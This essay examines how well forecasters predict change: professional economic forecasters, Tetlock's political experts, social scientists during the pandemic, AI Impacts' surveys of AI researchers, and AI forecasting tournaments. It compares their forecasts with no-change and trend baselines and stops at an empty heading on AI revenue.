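The economist Marco Del Negro reports a test of forecasters' ranges in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks participants how likely growth or inflation is to fall within each of several intervals, such as 2.5–2.9%. Del Negro and two colleagues used answers from 1982 to 2022 to work out how uncertain each forecaster was. They then divided the squared forecast errors by the variance that these answers implied. A well-calibrated group would average a ratio of 1.

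For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters' stated uncertainty implied. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time would do so only about 48–64% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought. The evidence of overconfidence is firm for output growth more than six quarters ahead, but much weaker for inflation, because the margin of error for inflation always included a ratio of 1.

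Squaring the errors removes their direction, so the ratio doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much growth or too little. If their medians were unbiased, forecasters with a ratio of four would only have needed ranges twice as wide. Wind costs fell below both the medians and the low estimates that experts gave in 2015, so those experts needed lower medians as well as wider ranges.

Forecasters don't always widen their ranges when the economy becomes harder to predict. When COVID-19 struck in 2020, their average uncertainty about output growth doubled. Their uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, although most of them sharply raised their inflation forecasts.

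## Scoring political and social forecasts

Political forecasts are mostly about events, such as whether a government will fall or a border will move, so a forecaster can give too little or too much probability to change. On questions a few years ahead, political experts have mostly given change too much probability.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Big Think, he gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in political science, economics, history and journalism. Most of the questions looked one, three or five years ahead.

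Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* gives examples of the three-way questions. An expert might judge whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the three answers, so six points meant a 60% chance.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with simple rules and with giving every answer the same probability. On average, the experts did slightly worse than rules that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. But they fell into two overlapping groups. One did worse than even equal probabilities, while the other did better and sometimes beat the rules as well.

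People often remember only the comparison of experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. But they accept that experts had trouble beating forecasts based on how often such events usually happen, on questions about leaders losing office, policy changes and economic indicators.

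The book's forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Experts also overpredicted rare events more than well-informed non-specialists did.

The three-way format may explain part of this. Someone who knows nothing about a question would sensibly give each answer a one-third chance, which puts the chance of change at 67%. If the status quo holds half the time, this person overpredicts change by 17 percentage points, even with no preference for dramatic forecasts. Forecasters who are unsure will lean the same way. The width of the middle answer matters too, because "no change" would be right more often if the middle band for growth ran from 1% to 4%.

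In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the study was hard on experts. Caplan argues that the questions were difficult and that the fixed answers helped random guessing by ruling out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Collins replies that the experts should be compared with the simple rules, and they did poorly against those.

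### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to secession or see a border change. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

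Tetlock and his colleagues chose countries for which the questions would be neither too easy nor impossible to answer. They left out places like Iceland, which nobody expects to build nuclear weapons, and kept those where an attentive reader of the news could imagine a change. The results therefore describe places that already looked unstable, and the share of countries that changed would be much smaller if all countries were included.

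The researchers compared the forecasters with two baselines. The no-change baseline gives every event a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of events that happened. The other baseline gives every event a probability equal to the rate at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Years ahead | Share that changed | Brier score, no change | Brier score, known frequency | Brier score, forecasters | Average forecast, in percentage points |
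|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 too high |
| Nuclear | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | about right |
| Nuclear | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 6 too high |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3 too low |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1 too low |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3 too low |

The forecasters beat both baselines on everything except the five-year nuclear questions, where almost nothing happened. They did so mainly by picking out the right countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts. Nuclear specialists gave India 75%, North Korea 72% and Pakistan 71%, while generalists put the three at just over 50%. All three went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. The specialists gave Taiwan 1% and Japan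 5%.

Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that every state needs much the same things to build a nuclear bomb, while borders change for many unrelated reasons.

Over 25 years, forecasters overpredicted nuclear changes and underpredicted border changes. They expected about 18% of the nuclear changes to happen, and 12% did, a pace ratio of about 0.7. They expected about 20% of the border changes, and 23% happened, a ratio of between 1.1 and 1.2. Tetlock and colleagues call the border error statistically insignificant, but their reported interval for all forecasters, 1 to 5 points too low, excludes zero.

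Both errors depend on only a few events. Nuclear specialists gave Iran 52% and Iraq 37%, which together make up about half of the probability they assigned to events that did not happen. If Iran had tested a bomb in time to count, their overestimate would have shrunk from about six points to about one. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia, so the questions were far from independent.

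The answer scale may also have affected the errors. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock told those who felt closer to zero than to 10% to round down. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. For events this rare, rounding down can remove much of the probability a forecaster had in mind. People also tend to raise their estimates too little when the period gets longer. That would make 25-year forecasts too low, but the nuclear forecasts were too high.

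People have overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons before. In 1963 President Kennedy projected that 25 or more states might come to have them, but by 2023 nine did.

### The Global Trends reports

Governments want intelligence agencies to tell them what will change, even though the best single guess is often that things will stay the same. Since 1997 the US National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends*, a series of reports on how the world might look 15 to 20 years later. In 2012 Tetlock and the political scientist Michael Horowitz reviewed these reports in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) includes an extract from their article.

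The 1997 report correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. It overpredicted change in North Korea, predicting that the country would be so transformed within fifteen years that military tension on the peninsula would end.

The best-known miss was in the other direction. *Global Trends 2015* came out less than a year before the September 11 attacks. It correctly predicted that terrorist groups would keep finding ways to attack American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but it did not mention al-Qaeda or a possible attack on American soil, according to The Washington Times (2012). Horowitz told the newspaper that people had noticed the growing threat in the 1990s but lacked the imagination to see where it might lead.

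This is weak evidence that the reports underpredicted change in general. Critics picked out the September 2001 attacks because they happened, and selecting forecasts by outcome makes even good forecasters look too cautious. A report that had named an attack on American soil would probably have named a dozen other disasters too, most of which would never have happened. A fair test would grade every claim in the reports, but most are too vague to grade. Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow* (2012) quotes Horowitz and Tetlock, who wanted the council to give "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities".

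### Social scientists in the pandemic

Forecasts about society are easier to score, because surveys track many attitudes month by month. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested whether researchers who study these attitudes can predict them. In spring 2020 it gave 86 teams 39 months of American data, ending in March 2020, on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. After six months, 120 teams, some of them new, used the latest data to forecast the remaining six months.

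The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical methods: the average of the past data, a random walk from the latest value (close to the no-change baseline), and a straight line through past values (a trend baseline). In the first round, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, explicit bias about women and careers. They did no better than 802 members of the public on eight of the measures. In the second round, they clearly beat all three methods on five measures.

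The scientists underpredicted change on many measures in the first round. Their forecasts started close to the last few values they had seen, from just before the pandemic or its first weeks, and then several measures moved sharply. The average error over the first six months was about 3.2 times the typical month-to-month change in the earlier data. It fell to 2.6 times over the last six months, even though those months were further ahead, because several measures had begun to return to their old levels.

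Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. The scientists' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy.

Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, asked for quicker judgements and found a different error. In April and early May 2020, 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, used a slider to predict how much various things would rise or fall in the United States over the next six months, one year and two years. On the ten predictions that could be checked at six months, the scientists got the direction right 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well.

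Most scientists correctly expected more depression and polarisation and less trust in other people, but they overestimated the size of these changes. Only 13% correctly predicted the direction of change in life satisfaction, and 17% did so for loneliness. Both scientists and the public generally expected worse outcomes than those that followed, whereas people had been too optimistic when predicting their own lives.

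At one year, with only five measures left to check, the scientists were right 35% of the time, well below chance. The share who were right about depression fell from 89% at six months to 9% at twelve, apparently because most had expected the rise to last.

The two studies covered the same country in the same year, but one found that forecasters predicted too little change and the other found that they predicted too much. The starting dates probably explain much of the difference. The Forecasting Collaborative's data ended in March 2020, so the upheaval of the following months counted as change the teams had missed. Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from April and May, when much of the upheaval had already happened, so a partial return to normal counted against anyone who had expected things to keep getting worse. The formats also differed. Rating future change on a slider encourages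 large answers, while seeing a chart of past values encourages forecasters to continue the line.

People are also poor at judging change after it has happened. In late 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked another group of psychologists to estimate the changes of the previous six months, and the psychologists got the direction right 52% of the time. *Perceived vs. Lived History In Times of Crisis* (Diep, Hutcherson and Grossmann, 2026) reported that 644 Americans, as a group, correctly identified the direction of change during the pandemic on only five of thirteen topics. So people's impression that forecasters missed a large change needs checking against data.

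### Many small risks

Someone who answered "no change" to every question in Tetlock's long-range study would usually have been right. After 25 years, 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions had ended with no change, even though the researchers had picked places where change seemed possible. For a single dated question, it therefore makes sense to start close to the status quo and move away only for good reasons.

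This advice does not imply that the world as a whole will stay much the same. Suppose there are twenty possible upheavals, such as a coup in one country, a debt crisis in another and a new epidemic, each with an independent 5% chance of happening in the next five years. For each one, the best guess is that it won't happen. But the chance that none of them happens is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. The chance of two or more is about 26%.

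The chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of each event and *n* is the number of events. Tetlock and colleagues use the same formula for a single risk over many years. A constant 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 22% chance over 25 years and 63% over a century. If the twenty upheavals keep the same risk for five periods of five years, the chance of at least one in 25 years is over 99%.

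A forecaster can therefore be right about nearly every question and wrong about the overall picture. Someone who says 0% for all twenty upheavals is right about nineteen of them on average, and gets almost as good a Brier score as someone who correctly says 5% for each. But answering 0% every time implies that nothing will happen, when there is a 64% chance that at least one upheaval will. Many of Tetlock's forecasters must have rounded 5% down to zero in this way. Staying close to the status quo usually works well on the short-term, dated questions that superforecasters are known for, but this habit may have hurt their forecasts about AI.

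The 64% depends on the risks being independent. If a single cause drove all twenty upheavals, they would happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one would be only 5%. Real risks are partly linked. The wars that followed the breakup of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union moved several borders, so treating each border as an independent risk would overstate how often something changes.

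However, the list includes only the twenty upheavals somebody thought of. If another twenty, equally likely and also independent, are missing from it, the chance of at least one upheaval rises from 64% to 87%. A forecaster's record on dated questions can't show whether the forecaster allowed for the missing ones. *Global Trends 2015* could have correctly assessed every risk it named and still have missed the attacks of 2001.

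A good record can also depend on a disaster not having happened yet. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons gave an average of 5% and generalists gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. We can't tell from this one outcome whether the specialists judged the risk better or the world was lucky.

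## Scoring surveys of AI researchers

Most of Tetlock's questions asked political experts whether something would change by a given date. AI researchers have more often estimated when a change will come, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected their estimates in four surveys. All the respondents had published in leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The 2016 forecasts looked good when first graded, but a forecast about mathematics from the 2024 survey missed by almost three decades.

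### How many answers become one date

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts don't answer its surveys. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that optimists about the field may be more likely to reply, but in 2023 the organisers found that most groups replied at similar rates.

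Some questions concern narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, and two concern all human work. The first of these two is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about full automation of labour, which is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

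AI Impacts also asks each question in two formats. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half say how likely the milestone is within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, which gives that person's probability for every year. It averages everyone's probabilities for each year and takes the year in which the average reaches 50% as the group's forecast. In the 2023 survey, the group's forecast for HLMI was 2047.

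An averaged forecast can hide deep disagreement. If half the respondents were sure a milestone would arrive by 2060 and the other half were sure it wouldn't, the average for 2060 would be 50%, although nobody thought the chances were even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar split in the 2023 answers about full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

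The curves can also distort what individuals said, because AI Impacts uses a type of curve that can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves, the overall results hardly changed.

### Grading the 2016 forecasts

In 2016, respondents forecast when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve the task in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) graded these forecasts about six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Levermore counted only public achievements and allowed a year for the work, so the forecasts had an effective horizon of about five and a half years.

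Levermore estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. The pace ratio is therefore 1.1, and the signed error is about 3 percentage points toward too little change. This is weak evidence that the respondents underpredicted change, because Levermore thought the true number of feasible tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

The two versions of Levermore's article give different Brier scores, 0.19 and 0.21. The method rounds each forecast to one of the survey's three probabilities, usually downward. Applying it to Levermore's table of forecasts and verdicts gives 0.21, so that is the figure to use. The no-change baseline scores 0.31, and the known-frequency baseline from Tetlock's long-range study scores 0.21. The respondents therefore did about as well as someone who knew the overall pace but nothing about the individual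 tasks, although the rounding worsens their score.

Levermore also tested whether other dates would have scored better. In the version that scored 0.21, placing every milestone 1.5 times as far away worsens the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (the article gives both), and placing every milestone 1.5 times as close worsens it to 0.29. Levermore concluded that the respondents would have been less accurate if they had been more bullish or more bearish.

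This supports the dates less than it seems to. With the same table and rounding rule, the later dates score about 0.24 and the earlier ones 0.25. Different verdicts on two of the 32 tasks could reverse either comparison, and some verdicts are debatable. Levermore marked writing a high-school history essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, while Alexander counted it as achieved that year.

AI progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower than forecast in game playing and robotics.

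Alexander compared the year in which each task happened with the median forecast. Six tasks happened earlier than forecast. Alexander counted another six as later, but Alexander's table shows nine, including those that were due by 2023 and had not happened. Only one task, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, missed the date by which respondents were 90% sure it would happen.

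The results also differ by forecast horizon. Eleven tasks had median dates between 2019 and 2023. None happened early, two happened in the forecast year, three happened up to a year late, and six had not happened when Alexander wrote. Another fifteen had a median date of 2026, and six had already happened by 2022. This looks like a small version of Amara's law, with researchers expecting too much change over a few years and too little over ten.

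But the subject matter may explain the pattern just as well as the horizon does. The overdue tasks included StarCraft, Atari games and laundry, while most of the early ones involved language, speech or code. Alexander also counted the ten-year forecasts too soon, because a task due in 2026 could already have been achieved early but could not yet be late. The median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have now passed, so a researcher could grade those tasks again without this bias.

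### Forecasting things that had already happened

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by early 2023, all before the median forecast date. It did eight of them before the date by which respondents had given it a 10% chance of doing so.

The count of nine early tasks and none late is weak evidence, because the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so no task could be late yet. The eight tasks that came before their 10% dates are better evidence, because only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have done so if those dates had been sound.

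Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the 2022 respondents gave 2027 as the median date for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker. By 2021, AI could group unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple sorting programs in Python, but the respondents placed both in 2025.

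Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do, and wondered whether they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended. Alexander's judges ruled that it achieved five more of the tasks. AI had not yet achieved these when people answered, so the question could not have confused respondents in the same way. The median forecasts for these tasks were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years.

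Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. This resembles Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, respondents' dates would have moved six years later if they always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. The typical date moved three years later.

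On this account the 2016 group was partly lucky, because habitual answers of five to ten years happened to suit that decade. The respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order.

People who always say "ten years" will expect too much change in a slow decade and too little in a fast one. The 2022 results show that the researchers underpredicted progress during a sudden acceleration, which may not indicate how well they would forecast a quieter period.

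### Revisions to the date for human-level AI

Nobody can score the forecasts for HLMI or full automation yet, but we can look at how they changed between surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved earlier twice, which is what one would expect on the revision test if respondents had underpredicted change. The first move was tiny in calendar terms. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) preferred to count the years remaining, and noted that a preliminary version of the 2022 forecast had brought HLMI from 45 years away to 37. This is fair because six uneventful years could have justified a date six years later.

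The 13-year shift in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is much larger, but it probably reflects one surprise shared by thousands of researchers, the release of ChatGPT in between. The respondents were also mostly different people each time (only 45 of those who answered in 2022 had answered in 2016), so some of the change could come from who replied.

Other forecasts moved the opposite way. The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey whose overall HLMI date did not differ significantly from the 2016 result. Its organisers also asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. Following the same people is a better test than comparing different groups, and these people had concluded that they had expected change too soon.

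The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again. But there have been few independent revisions, and the largest followed the release of a single product. The revisions show that researchers underestimated progress in 2022 and 2023, but give little reason to expect the next revision to move dates earlier too.

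### The mathematics forecast

The worst miss so far is in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat. In the December 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

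In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. An achievement that the researchers had placed about 29 years away took less than two.

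The forecast had not been improving, either. The expected wait was 27 years in 2023 and about 29 at the end of 2024, so the date moved later during a year of rapid progress in AI, as Platt's law would predict.

Forecasts of less famous mathematics were also too late. The median date for AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey, 2037 in the 2022 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. The 2016 respondents did give AI a 10% chance of proving top-journal theorems by 2026, so the outcome fell at the edge of their range.

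Many people now cite the mathematics forecast because it was so far off, so it is a selected example, like Ridley's successful inventions. Unlike those inventions, it comes from a question that AI Impacts wrote down before anyone knew the answer. But the same surveys also asked about games and household tasks that came later than expected, and a fair account has to count both kinds of error.

The respondents also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected machines to outperform people at every task (HLMI) in 2047, but not to solve a Millennium-type problem until 2050. Similarly, Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that an AI solving a Millennium problem would be the time to panic.

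Instead, AI solved these problems while people still did many ordinary tasks better, so it is risky to apply the error in mathematics to the date for HLMI. Dividing every wait by fifteen, as the mathematics result might suggest, would cut the 2023 group's expected wait for HLMI from 24 years to less than two, and HLMI would have arrived by 2025.

### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation an even chance by 2116. The two definitions are almost the same, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. In 2016 the gap was 77 years.

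One difference is that the question about full automation came after a series of questions about specific occupations. Automation may seem harder when people picture surgeons or shop assistants one at a time than when they think about tasks in general. Alexander thinks most researchers had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot, in which case small changes in wording could affect their answers.

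The format matters as well. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski reports them.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation | 70 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The effect of question format is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore checked ten of these tasks from the 2016 survey and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

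Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski merged the HLMI and full-automation questions and used the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the commonly quoted HLMI date from the same respondents. Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience and has little confidence that it is better than the mean. Adamczewski recommends summarizing the results as a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

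So the direction of a future error could depend on which question a grader picks. Suppose machines first become able to do every task and every occupation in 2060. The 2023 respondents' HLMI forecast would be 13 years too early, their full-automation forecast 56 years too late, and Adamczewski's combined forecast 13 years too late. Adamczewski also found that the HLMI result has received far more coverage than the full-automation result, so critics and defenders of the researchers will probably both start from the HLMI date, the earliest of the three.

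This problem affects comparisons between surveys less, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. The expected dates for HLMI and full automation were both earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The error in the mathematics forecast is also too large for wording to explain. Even if a different format had halved the expected wait of 29 years, as it did for HLMI, the forecast would still have been more than twelve years too late.

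## Scoring AI forecasting tournaments and panels

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys gave quick opinions, and rewording a question moved some of their answers by decades. Tournaments and panels ask narrower questions, record a probability or a range with most answers, and score people afterwards. Three such exercises now have results for AI: a 2022 tournament, an open survey about 2025, and a panel that has answered new questions roughly once a month since mid-2025. The tournament's participants and the panel expected far too little progress in AI. The open survey's respondents were about right on most benchmarks and least accurate on revenue and public opinion.

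### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four results that AI later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

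| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Large language models produced all four results, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the results were as closely linked as possible, that chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, which would still make the outcome a large surprise. The experts' probabilities imply a chance between 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

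The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where actual scores landed at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

The tournament's forecasters also expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and individually they failed to beat the no-change and trend baselines. These findings seem to conflict with the idea that people expect too little change, because a no-change baseline should then do even worse than they do.

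An invented example shows how all of this can be true. Suppose a forecaster answers 38 questions about whether something will change, and four of the changes happen, all in AI. The forecaster gave each of those four a 10% chance and each of the other 34 a 15% chance. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.105, the same as that of the no-change baseline, which gives every change a probability of zero. The forecaster badly underestimated change in AI but overestimated change overall, because the probabilities add up to 5.5 expected changes and only four happened.

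Something like this also explains why superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although the experts assigned 2.5 times as much probability to the AI results. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

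The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that most people share, as they did on AI. The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so the results don't show whose long-range views to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

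### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand a year later in a survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

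These people therefore expected rapid change from the start. The pace ratios in the table are on a linear scale, except for revenue, which is on a logarithmic scale. Participants could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
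| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.5 | 58% |
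| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 73% |

The outcome exceeded the median forecast in five of the seven rows, though only barely for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Even if the medians were sound, outcomes would exceed them in five or more rows at least 23% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that the group underpredicted change in general. The median pace ratio is 1.1. The ranges were also about the right width, since on average 77% of them contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%.

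Small differences in the benchmark rows mean little because the tests and reported scores were not consistent. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the last column for that row may refer to the lower figure. For FrontierMath, many participants took a score of about 25% as their starting point, which came from OpenAI's own testing of its model o3. When Epoch AI tested o3, the best score was 18.7%.

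AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that forecasts were generally higher after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The early and late forecasts combined were almost exactly right, partly by luck.

Participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, though their reasons still look sensible. Some argued that AI companies trained their models to do well on it, and others that benchmark scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the scale. They forecast scores close to 90%, roughly where they expected progress to level off. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to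 reach the median forecast. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in its AI 2027 scenario, in which the score reached 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Few participants explained their answers, but those who did often overlooked the existing trend and stressed how hard the test was. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests invites scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore reflected what they expected companies to disclose as well as what they thought AI could do.

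A similar worry may have lowered forecasts of the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The survey asked whether the company would raise its rating in four areas. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and raised its rating in the other three. Participants had given those increases chances of 60% (cybersecurity), 65% (the ability to act autonomously) and 30% (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). They expected one or two increases, and three happened. The 30% was low mainly because participants doubted that AI could give a beginner useful help in making such weapons. They were considering whether a model could invent a new kind of threat, which OpenAI's standard for a "high" rating didn't require.

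### Revenue in 2025

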